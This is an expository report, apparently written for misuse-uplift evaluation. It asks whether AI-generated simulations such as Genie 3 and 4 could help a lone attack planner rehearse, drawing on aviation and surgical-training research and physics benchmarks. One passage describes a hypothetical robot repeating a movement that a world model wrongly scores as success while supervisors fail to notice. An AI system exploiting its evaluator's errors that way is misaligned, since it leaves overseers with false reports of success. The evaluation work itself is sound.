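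It is uncertain how much the exercise contributed to the crash. The NTSB concluded only that it "could have" misled the first officer, and many other pilots took the same course without crashing. Two colleagues remembered the first officer overreacting to wake turbulence on flights in 1997, but the first officer's simulator training did not start until November of that year, so the habit may have been older than the exercise. After one of those flights, the first officer told the captain that the airline's course had taught pilots to use the rudder that way, though this may have referred to its classroom lessons. The NTSB ultimately blamed the first officer's use of the pedals, and named the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training as contributing factors. Two board members voted against listing the rudder design ahead of the training, according to a later NTSB letter.

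### Simulations that look right and respond wrongly

An AI system that generates convincing scenes has high physical fidelity by definition. Evidence from pilots and medical trainees suggests that physical fidelity alone is a poor guide to how well people will perform after practising in a simulator. If the scenes also respond wrongly to the user's actions, practice could leave people no better prepared than before, or less prepared.

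Users may not notice a simulator's errors. In a 1975 experiment that Vaden describes, researchers made a simulator tilt at random when trainee pilots turned, so that it sometimes leaned the wrong way. None of the trainees remarked on it, and none recalled anything odd when the researchers asked. In 1997, an American Airlines manager warned that the airline's simulators did not accurately reproduce how aircraft behave in some extreme conditions, and would probably give pilots false confidence. To identify such problems, the manager could draw on the views of manufacturers' test pilots, who had flown the real aircraft, but someone practising alone in a generated scene would usually have no comparable source.

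Only some errors in a simulator do harm. A building of the wrong colour matters little to someone learning to steer, but a simulated car that grips the road too well could teach them to take corners too fast. People who go on to practise the real task can often correct such habits, just as the pilots trained without motion soon caught up, but an attack planner who makes a single attempt has no chance to do so.

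Evaluators estimating uplift should not judge a simulator's training value by how realistic it looks, because a crude simulation that responds correctly may help people more than a beautiful one that doesn't. They need to check the responses that users' decisions depend on, and allow for the possibility that the simulator makes users less capable.

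## How much does the benefit depend on accurate feedback?

Even when a simulator responds correctly, its users may learn little unless they find out what they did wrong and why. A darts player can see that a dart landed too far left, but may need a coach to point out that their elbow is drifting outwards. *Virtual reality (VR) as a simulation modality for technical skills acquisition* calls information about the outcome "knowledge of results" and information about technique "knowledge of performance".

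### Practice with and without correction

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have run several randomised trials that varied the feedback but kept the simulator the same. Medical students removed a virtual brain tumour using two instruments that pushed back against their hands, while trying not to cause bleeding or damage healthy tissue. An AI system trained on performances by neurosurgeons and students scored the participants from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

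Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, gave 70 students five practice operations of five minutes each. One group got no feedback, only time between attempts to reflect and set goals, and its average score went from −0.53 to −0.56. A second group had an AI tutor that measured each attempt and showed students what to improve, with videos of good and bad technique. Its average rose from −0.57 to 0.14.

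In a later analysis, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) found that by the fifth attempt the students without feedback removed the tumour faster but also damaged healthy tissue at a higher rate. Perhaps they could more easily see how much tumour was left than how much harm they were doing. They had only 25 minutes of practice, so the trial doesn't rule out that more practice without feedback would have helped.

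A third group, which had remote lessons from trainee neurosurgeons, did not improve on the AI score either. But experts who watched videos of a final, harder operation, without knowing who had taught whom, found smaller differences between the groups. They gave the AI tutor's students an average of 4.63 out of 7, the instructors' students 4.40 and the students without feedback 3.86, differences that chance could explain. They also rated both taught groups as significantly more careful with tissue than the group without feedback. The instructors did not know what the AI system measured, so the tutor's students may have had a large lead on the AI score partly because they were taught what it measured.

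### What students learned from AI tutors

Two later trials used an AI tutor that spoke to students while they operated. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a human instructor and with a display of scores after each attempt. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two kinds of human teaching. In both kinds, the AI system told the instructor when a student made an error, and the instructor then either read out the AI tutor's words or chose their own. Both trials ended with a harder operation on the same simulator, without feedback.

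| Trial | Feedback during practice | Average AI score on the harder operation |
|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 97 students | Scores after each attempt | −0.34 |
| | AI tutor | −0.23 |
| | Human instructor | −0.26 |
| Giglio and colleagues, 87 students | AI tutor | −0.35 |
| | Human instructor using the AI tutor's words | −0.32 |
| | Human instructor using AI error data and own words | −0.14 |

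In the 2024 trial, the AI tutor's students clearly outscored both other groups by the end of practice. On the harder operation, the differences could have been due to chance, although experts who watched the videos rated the AI tutor's students above those who had seen only scores. In the 2025 trial, the students with a personal instructor led on the fifth practice attempt but not on the sixth, when the feedback stopped. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired. Or prompts may improve performance partly by telling students what to do at that moment, in which case scores during coached practice overstate what they have learned.

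The personally taught students nevertheless did significantly better than both other groups on the harder operation. The AI tutor had only six fixed phrases. When it detected a risk of bleeding, for example, it told students that "careful control of bleeding will improve your performance", which doesn't explain how to control it. An instructor could watch the student's hands and explain what to do. A follow-up analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025), found that the personally taught students needed about a third fewer corrections on their third attempt than on their second. They also removed less healthy tissue than the AI tutor's students. However, one instructor taught the whole group, so the advantage may be partly due to that instructor's skill.

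Feedback on a few measurements can also change skills that nobody is scoring. The tutor in the 2022 trial taught four things, such as keeping the instruments close together. In 2023, Fazlollahi and colleagues examined 180 measurements and found 52 outside the tutor's lessons that had changed significantly among its students but not among those without feedback. Chance would produce about nine significant changes in 180 tests. The tutored students did less damage to healthy tissue, but they moved their dominant hand more slowly than the surgeons and removed the tumour more slowly than the students without feedback. The gap in removal speed was about a third of the surgeons' average speed.

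Reviews published in 2026 suggest that AI feedback helps with physical procedures, though few trials compare it with human teaching. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 randomised trials with 546 participants. For surgical and other invasive procedures, the effect size was 0.55 in favour of AI-assisted training, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 71 per cent of those taught in other ways, from expert lessons to written instructions. For tutors and simulated patients based on large language models, the difference was not statistically significant. Their average benefit must have been larger, because the average effect across all the trials was 0.80, but the results varied too much to rule out chance.

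*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) found only three trials comparing AI tutors directly with human experts. The pooled difference was not significant, but results varied so much between trials that this is poor evidence that the two are equally good. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies and found a small advantage for AI on experts' ratings, with low certainty.

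The McGill trials tested students only on the simulator, so they cannot show whether better feedback led to better surgery on patients. The trials also used accurate measurements of what the students did and a standard based on real surgeons, and someone practising alone in a generated scene may have neither.

### Learning from a single attempt

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the person needs prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions even though Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgements, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. Experienced nurses can meet both conditions, and some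 recognise an infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect any reliable public clue.

A one-off operation may partly meet the first condition, because Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, where the outcome is uncertain but skill still improves the odds. The second condition is harder to meet. A wedding planner who has organised 200 weddings has learned what tends to go wrong, but a couple organising their own has had no such practice. An organisation that has carried out many operations is more like the planner, and a lone individual is more like the couple. The couple can still follow a checklist, since Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, not to every kind of planning. They would need intuition mainly for events the checklist did not cover.

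A simulation could solve this problem by offering hundreds of attempts, but only if what people learn from them is also true outside the simulation. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked environments" for situations that teach people the wrong lessons. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing between patients, and so infected them. Each new case seemed to confirm the doctor's intuition.

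### When one model produces both the outcome and the grade

An engineered simulator can also mislead people, as American Airlines' wake turbulence exercise did. But engineers can inspect its rules, and experts can separately decide what counts as good performance. A generative world model uses the same learned predictions to determine both what happens after each action and whether the action appears to succeed.

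Suppose a learner practises parking in a generated street and turns the wheel too late. A real car would scrape a bollard. If the model's training videos contained few collisions, it might show the car parking neatly, because most recorded attempts end that way. The learner would see a success and repeat the mistake. A second AI system grading the video would miss the error, because the video shows a well-parked car.

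*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical example of a similar problem in robots. A robot that learns inside a world model may find a movement that the model wrongly predicts will complete the task, and keep repeating it. Human supervisors may not notice, because the predicted scenes look coherent.

Parmar also warns that errors can accumulate as a simulation runs, because each prediction builds on earlier ones. The survey's own experiment provides little evidence for this. Parmar altered the first input to a small world model. At the next step, its error was 2.26 times that of a comparison model that kept no memory of earlier steps, but by the fifth step it was only about 2% of the comparison model's error. Larger models may behave differently.

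Anyone who tries many approaches in a simulation and keeps those that work will unintentionally keep some that work only because the simulation is wrong. Suppose a pupil tests 100 designs for a spaghetti bridge, five of which would hold the required weight. The simulation passes those five, but also passes ten that would collapse. It is correct for 90 of the 100 designs, yet two-thirds of the designs it passes would fail. Running the simulation again would not reveal the faulty designs if it made the same errors each time.

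### Confidence after simulated success

False successes can also make people overconfident. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not how good it is, so weak evidence can be very persuasive when it is repeated. Fifty successful runs in one simulation may feel like fifty separate pieces of evidence, even though a single error in the model could explain them all.

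Research on automation bias supports the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Studies in aviation and other settings have found that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag. A simulated rehearsal could encourage both errors, by showing a bad choice succeeding and by omitting a problem that would occur in reality.

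Parmar argues that automation bias is especially severe with world models, because a detailed scene of the future seems more authoritative than a simple label or score. People also learn to trust a system from its average performance, so they may keep trusting it in the unusual situations where it is least reliable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about highly realistic outputs. These are plausible extensions of older research, but Parmar reports no experiment with human users, and the roadmap cites a 1997 paper.

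The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Kahneman and Klein suggest that some experts are less prone to overconfidence because mistakes would put them in danger. An attack planner may face similar risks, but those experts also had clear feedback from real work. Overconfidence could make a planner more willing to go ahead, but it would not make them more capable.

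### Feedback from outside the simulation

Users can check a simulation's feedback against real experience. A learner driver could practise on an AI-generated street during the week and drive a real car with an instructor on Saturday. The instructor would soon notice if the learner had picked up a habit of turning too late. With regular correction, even a flawed simulation might reduce the number of lessons the learner needs.

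Outside feedback can correct a simulation's errors only if it covers the responses the simulation gets wrong and arrives before the mistake matters. It also has to come from reality or from someone who knows the real task well. A friend who has practised only in the same simulation may have learned the same errors.

How much people rely on AI also depends on how easily they can check its answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task unaided. A plan for a single operation is harder to check than a design for a spaghetti bridge, which the pupil can test by building one and hanging a weight from it.

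Developers could build some warnings into the simulation. Parmar recommends showing users how uncertain a prediction is, flagging situations unlike those in the training data, and checking predictions against physical laws. Developers can estimate uncertainty by running several models and seeing whether they disagree. Such comparisons would catch some errors, but models trained on similar recordings could agree on a wrong outcome.

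Developers would still need measurements from the real world to know whether the warnings worked. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls for public investment in the science of measuring how closely simulated environments match physical reality. In response, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) added the validity of the simulated environment to a framework for AI oversight.

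To get outside feedback, a lone attack planner would have to find an experienced person or practise in reality. A simulation is attractive mainly because it might replace both.

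## Does rehearsal prepare people for what they did not expect?

Accurate feedback can improve how people handle the events in a simulation, but a real operation may also involve events the simulation left out. A pianist accompanying a singer may know a song by heart, but if the singer skips a verse, the pianist has to notice, work out where the singer has gone and catch up. Playing the song from start to finish a hundred times makes the pianist more fluent but gives no practice at this. Similarly, people who face an unexpected event have to recognise that their routine no longer fits before they can change it.

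### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. According to a press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly in a simulator when emergencies arose just as they had in training. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Geven said this was because standard drills never make pilots practise recognising an emergency in its different forms.

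Reports of real incidents show a similar contrast. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reviewed 107 reports that aviation staff had filed voluntarily. Crews handled 19 of 22 "textbook" emergencies well. These were usually single faults that crews had often practised handling and had a good checklist for. Only six of the other 85 incidents went well. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, concludes from these figures that lack of anticipation disrupts people much more than a threat's severity does. The figures can't separate the two effects, because the other incidents were often more complicated. Some also went badly because of poor checklists or mistakes by people outside the cockpit.

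In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had twenty airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots then faced an identical stall twice, with only the circumstances changed. In one test, they knew it was coming. In the other, they thought they were starting a different experiment, and the researchers distracted them with a question just as the stall began.

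| Step in the recovery | Pilots who managed it when expecting the stall | Pilots who managed it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before other large movements | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to stall warnings and avoided further ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

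No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when expecting the stall, although all of them recovered safely both times. The researchers explain the difference using frames, the sets of linked knowledge and procedures that people use to interpret situations. Pilots had the right frame ready when they expected a stall, but had to find it during the emergency when they were surprised. The distracting question may account for some of the difference. The pilots had also practised only briefly, and full training might have made them less vulnerable to surprise.

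Being startled may impair people's performance more than being surprised. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots respond to spoken numbers while flying eight simulated flights, some with sudden faults or loud noises. The more startled pilots were, the more slowly they responded, but surprise had no significant effect. A simulator can easily surprise its users but can't easily startle them when they know they are safe. Rehearsal on a screen therefore probably leaves out much of the stress of a real emergency.

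### Predictable and varied practice

In 2018, most of the researchers behind the stall experiment tested whether varied practice prepares pilots better for a new problem. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulator learning to handle engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar light aeroplane. The researchers told ten of them in advance what would fail and had them repeat the same few failures. They told the other ten only that something would go wrong, and varied the type of failure, its timing and the wind. These pilots did not learn what had failed or how to respond until they had tried once to deal with it.

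All 20 then flew from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each fault separately, but had never had to work out how to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

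The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to anything they had practised. This time, the groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the fault. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots how the aeroplane behaves with uneven engine power, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. With only nine usable results in each group, however, the test could easily have missed a modest general benefit.

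The difference in landings is striking for such a small experiment and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, the researchers ran the test in the same simulator soon after the pilots had practised in it, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a real aircraft. They also moved three pilots from one group to the other to balance the groups' experience.

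No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest follow-up is a computer game experiment, *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022). Its results are less favourable to varied practice. The 76 volunteers steered a spacecraft and cleared three types of space mine, each requiring a different series of key presses. One group practised one type per session, another mixed the types from the start, and a third began with separate types and gradually mixed them.

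When the mines later appeared in mixed order, the group that had practised one type at a time was slowest and made more errors starting the procedure. But when a new type of mine required combining two familiar procedures, the group that had practised the types in mixed order from the start made the most errors. Both effects had disappeared a week later. The volunteers played at home, and 33 of the 110 people who signed up dropped out, so the experiment is weak evidence about professional training.

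The results may differ because the tasks were different. The pilots could work out how to land if they understood how uneven power affects an aeroplane, and varied practice gave them more chances to learn this. In the game, players had to recall and combine key sequences, which they may have learned better through repetition. If so, variety helps most when the practice problems and the new one share a principle that people can learn.

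### Why varied practice can slow learning at first

A pupil who does 20 long divisions in a row never has to decide whether to divide. If the homework mixes division with other problems, the pupil has to choose a method each time, which takes longer and causes more mistakes. Psychologists think this teaches people to match a method to a problem. Changing the details of each problem also helps, because it shows people which details matter. The pilots who practised with different winds and timings, for example, could learn which features of a failure stayed the same.

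This extra work can make people look worse during practice. In the 2018 experiment, pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the rudder failures than those who knew what was coming. An evaluator who saw only the practice session might have concluded that the predictable training was better. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) challenged the common assumption that whatever speeds up improvement during training also helps people remember a skill and use it elsewhere.

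Making mistakes during training can also be useful. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 2,183 participants, examined training in which people explore a task for themselves and instructors encourage them to make errors and learn from them. The average effect size was 0.44 in favour of this approach. It was 0.80 on tasks with a different structure from the ones people had practised, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 79 per cent of those taught in other ways. A simulation that showed mistakes succeeding would remove this benefit.

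### Experienced professionals and beginners

Researchers call someone who performs familiar tasks quickly and accurately a routine expert, and someone who can also adapt to unfamiliar situations an adaptive expert. Long experience does not guarantee adaptive expertise. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes research in which some pilots with relatively few flight hours used their experience to manage an unexpected event, while some with many more hours failed to do so.

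Teaching people a general method for handling surprises has had limited success outside the simulator. Hancock and colleagues describe a course that taught 19 pilots to calm themselves, assess the situation and then question their assumptions. The pilots handled unexpected events better in the evaluation and said they planned to use the method. When the researchers followed up, only a small percentage of the pilots who had faced an unexpected situation at work had used it. The course was short, and some of the pilots' colleagues had not taken it.

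These findings may not apply to beginners. The pilots in the 2018 experiment had an average of more than 7,000 flight hours, so they could concentrate on what was new about the aeroplane. A beginner has to learn the basic skills and how to adapt them at the same time. Burian and colleagues report that stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, but has much less effect on well-learned physical skills. Beginners have few such skills, so an unexpected event could disrupt even the parts of a task they had practised.

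The volunteers in the computer game were closer to beginners, and those who had the most varied practice did worst with the new mine. But beginners can still learn something about performing under pressure. In one experiment, 30 people who had never flown learned basic skills in a flight simulator, and some of them also practised coping with stress. Those who did later flew a real aeroplane more smoothly during a stressful task than those who did not. The real flight makes this useful evidence, but flying smoothly is different from working out what to do when a plan fails.

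A lone attack planner would probably gain less from varied rehearsal than these professionals did, at least until the planner had mastered the basic skills. This is an inference from studies of other tasks, since no published experiment appears to compare beginners and professionals on the same unexpected problem.

### Three kinds of contingency

How much rehearsal helps also depends on how the contingency relates to what the simulation contains. Some contingencies are foreseen. For example, a rail traveller might know that a connection is tight and have practised finding the next train. Others fall within a known range, such as a delay of any length at any station on the route. The traveller can't practise every combination but can practise a good sample. The third kind are events that the simulator's designer didn't anticipate and its training data didn't include, like the strike missing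 from the simulated rail journeys described earlier.

*Human capability to cope with unexpected events* describes a similar classification by the researcher Ron Westrum. Regular threats happen often enough for people to develop a standard response. Irregular threats are too varied for that and require improvisation, while unexampled events are so far outside people's experience that they have to rethink what is happening. Westrum's categories depend on what people have experienced, whereas the three kinds of contingency here depend on what the simulation can produce. Railway staff would consider a strike a regular threat, but a simulator's designer might still leave it out.

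Ordinary drills work well for foreseen contingencies, as the 747 pilots showed. The 2018 experiment suggests that varied practice helps with contingencies from a known range and with new combinations of familiar problems. There is very little evidence that practice helps with wholly unfamiliar problems. The closest test was the faulty airspeed indicator, where the experiment found no clear benefit.

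### Would an endless supply of scenarios help?

A generative world model could produce far more scenarios than a human instructor could write, which should help people prepare for rare events that the model can generate. Suppose a certain kind of delay appears in one of every 1,000 generated rail journeys. A traveller who practises 100 journeys has about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it, and one who practises 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. But if the model never generates a strike, the traveller won't encounter one however many journeys they practise.

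Endless scenarios may still help with events the model cannot generate. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 6* (2022) argues that drills with unexpected situations help organisations prepare for surprises, even if nobody knows what form the surprises will take. A traveller who has dealt with hundreds of different delays may have learned to check for alternatives early and keep some spare time, which would also help in a strike. The meta-analysis of error management training supports this, because the training helped most on tasks unlike those people had practised.

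A generator might also combine events in ways its designer never considered. Airline training could do much more to prepare crews for the unexpected. Burian and colleagues found that instructors often reset the simulator after each fault to save time, and that crews rarely, if ever, practise a problem that has no checklist. Instructors also struggle to play air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics realistically while they run the simulator. An AI system could take over some of these roles if its simulated people behaved realistically enough.

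Hancock and colleagues argue, by contrast, that people can't train for what is unknown, and that training for unexpected events depends on how well someone can imagine and simulate them. A generator doesn't remove this limit, because the events it produces still depend on what it learned from its training data. Thousands of scenarios may also differ only in details that don't matter, such as the colour of the trains. And when a model produces an event unlike anything in its recordings, we have less reason to trust its prediction of what happens next. The traveller might learn from the simulation that replacement buses always arrive within ten minutes, and then rely on them when no buses are running.

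A good scenario generator is more likely to help people with unfamiliar combinations of familiar problems than with events outside its training data. It could help with those events only by building general habits, and the evidence that people carry such habits into unrelated situations is weak. No published experiment appears to have tested whether practice with AI-generated scenarios helps people handle events the system could not produce.

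### Opponents who change their behaviour

All these studies assume that nobody is trying to defeat the person who practises. An engine doesn't fail differently because the pilot has rehearsed. But many activities involve an opponent who responds, and then even a simulation based on accurate records can mislead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a footballer scores 60 per cent of penalties when the goalkeeper dives the right way and 90 per cent when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. In a simulator based on old matches, the goalkeeper dives to the footballer's left 70 per cent of the time, so the footballer learns to shoot right and scores 81 per cent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). But by the time of the real match, goalkeepers have noticed that players favour the right and always dive that way, so the footballer scores only 60 per cent. Tossing a coin to choose a side would have given 75 per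 cent, whatever the goalkeeper did.

The simulator reproduced the old matches accurately, but the goalkeepers had changed. More practice against the same simulated goalkeeper would only have made the footballer more committed to shooting to the right. If many players trained on the same simulator, goalkeepers could also find out what those players had learned from it. Practice might still help with skills that don't depend on the opponent, such as striking the ball accurately.

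Even when someone makes only one attempt, the opponent may have learned from other people's attempts and can react during this one. A simulator could offer practice against many kinds of opponent, including some that adapt, but its users would still need to know whether real opponents adapt in the same way.

Organisations can reduce this problem by asking an experienced colleague to play the opponent and look for weaknesses in a plan. The colleague can try something that no recording contains and explain afterwards why it worked. Someone working alone would probably have to rely on an AI opponent, without knowing how closely it resembles a real one.

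## What can AI simulate of the physical world, and how accurately?

People can learn more from a generated scene if things in it behave as they would in reality. Since 2024, developers have made these scenes sharper, more responsive and longer-lasting. Results from tests of their physics are less impressive, although one large robotics study found that a world model could predict which versions of a robot's software would do best in the real world.

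### Generating a scene frame by frame

While someone explores a generated street, a typical world model repeats these steps for each new frame:

1. It compresses the latest frames of video into a compact set of numbers.
2. It adds the user's action, such as turning left.
3. It predicts the numbers for the next frame.
4. It turns those numbers into a picture and displays it.
5. It adds the new frame to its record of past frames and starts again.

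Models carry out the third step in different ways. Autoregressive models predict the future one piece at a time, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it in stages until a picture is left. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes GAIA-1, an early driving model that combines the two. One part predicts a compressed version of how the scene will develop, and a diffusion model turns that prediction into video.

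During training, the developer gives the model part of a recorded video and adjusts the model until its predictions resemble what came next. To learn that bollards are solid, the model needs recordings in which cars hit bollards and stop.

### Why errors accumulate

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second, and almost all of them depend on frames it generated earlier. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that inaccuracies therefore tend to build up, which makes an interactive world harder to generate than an ordinary video.

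A simple formula shows how much depends on what happens to old errors. Let Eₙ be the error after n frames, e the new error that each frame adds, and g the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks from one frame to the next. Then:

Eₙ₊₁ = g × Eₙ + e

Suppose each frame moves a lamp post another millimetre to the left. If old errors carry over unchanged (g = 1), the post is 24 centimetres out of place after ten seconds and 1.44 metres after a minute. If the model corrects one per cent of the existing error in each frame (g = 0.99), the error levels off at about 10 centimetres. If each frame makes the existing error one per cent worse (g = 1.01), the post is about a metre out of place after ten seconds, and the scene soon stops making sense.

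A real video model does not apply a single value of g, the acceleration due to gravity. It can keep a lamp post in place relatively easily while the post stays in view, because earlier frames show where it was. A ball bouncing along a kerb is harder to simulate, since a small error in one bounce changes the next.

An engineered simulator avoids some of this drift by storing the state of every object, such as its position and speed. If a learner driver looks away from a bollard and then back, the simulator looks up the bollard's coordinates and draws it in the same place. A world model like Genie 3 has to infer from past frames what should be there. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that in Oasis, a generated imitation of the game Minecraft, players who looked straight up or down found themselves in a new world. Genie 3 does much better, with a visual memory of about a minute.

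Errors also accumulate in engineered simulators. If an engineer enters the wrong value for tyre grip, the simulated car will drift further from its true path at every bend. But the engineer can find the wrong value and correct it, whereas a generative world model has no separate setting for grip to correct.

Developers put up with this because engineered simulators take so much work to build. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone has to create or collect every object, that people and soft materials are very hard to simulate, and that making the scene look real can take experts months. A generative model can produce a crumpled cloth without anyone writing rules for cloth.

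### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 can do

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It generates sound as well as pictures, and users can change a scene by typing instructions while they explore it. At first, only selected testers could use it, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026). Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

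| Model | Announced | How long a user can explore without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Up to a minute |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | A few minutes in the research version, three minutes for subscribers since November 2026 |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | About a minute |

In practice, Genie 2 often started generating nonsense well before the minute was up, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*. The three-minute sessions come from AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). For Genie 4, gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) gives a limit of roughly two minutes, but Google DeepMind's own product page, *Genie 4*, gives "around a minute". The newest model is therefore the most realistic of the three but does not offer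 the longest sessions.

The product page also lists Genie 4's limitations. Objects can change or disappear, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. DeepMind calls complex interactions between users and several independent characters an unsolved research problem. Text is often illegible unless the user included it in the scene description.

Genie 3 also limits what users can practise. They can type a request for rain or a new character, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that the range of actions users can perform directly is limited. Someone might be able to walk around a generated kitchen but not chop an onion. A minute is long enough to practise reversing into a parking space, but too short for most tasks with many steps.

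### Generated versions of real places

In May 2026, Google connected Genie 3 to Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Users can choose a place in the United States and explore a generated world that begins there. According to *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026), only the starting location is tied to the photographs. The model generates what users see as they move away from that location.

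The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* noted soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in the early examples. Genie 4 may have fewer of these flaws, but DeepMind still warns that it cannot simulate real places with perfect accuracy.

Making a simulation look more realistic would not by itself make it more accurate. A photograph of the front of a café doesn't show whether there is a side door. A model can generate a plausible one because many cafés have side doors, and users might reasonably assume it exists. A more realistic image would make it harder to tell that the model made up the door.

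People can also learn a lot about a place without AI, because anyone can already look at the original photographs, which may be out of date but record what was there. A generated version lets users move more freely and change the weather, but it mixes recorded details with invented ones. One use Google suggests, a simulated scuba dive around a flooded Golden Gate Bridge, doesn't require an accurate map.

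### Other systems and safeguards

Several companies and research groups build world models for narrower purposes. Wayve, a British self-driving company, uses its GAIA models to generate road scenes, and Waymo, a US competitor, has used Genie to do the same. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a driving model trained on both general video and data from real drives. General video shows a wider range of scenes and movements, but it lacks the labels and measurements that engineers need to control a simulated road.

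Google says it ran internal safety evaluations of Genie 4 to prevent harmful or malicious content, and gave trusted testers access before anyone else. It also adds an invisible watermark to everything the model generates, which helps other people recognise a clip as artificial but doesn't affect what the user learns from the clip. DeepMind's product page doesn't report any test of whether using Genie 4 makes people better at real tasks, harmful or otherwise.

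These safeguards apply to models that people use through Google's own services. Other developers have released video models that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and a small version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3. Developers have much less control over how people use a model on their own computers. Published tests of how well these models simulate physics are therefore relevant to misuse, although the tests mostly involve short clips that users watch rather than worlds they explore.

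### How well video models predict physics

The best-known test is Physics-IQ, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed 66 simple experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They gave video models the start of each recording, or a single frame from it, and compared the five seconds the models generated next with the real footage. The score combines measures of where, when and how much things moved, and how closely the generated images matched the real ones.

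The researchers filmed every experiment twice, because real events, such as dominoes falling, never happen exactly the same way twice. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the first recording as closely as the second recording does. The best of the eight models they tested scored 29.5. In one failed video, a lit candle appeared from nowhere when a burning match touched water, although each frame looked realistic.

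To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed another AI system pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. For videos by OpenAI's Sora, it was right only 55.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, but they had the lowest physics score, 10, partly because Sora often cut to a different camera angle, against instructions, and the scoring penalises cuts heavily.

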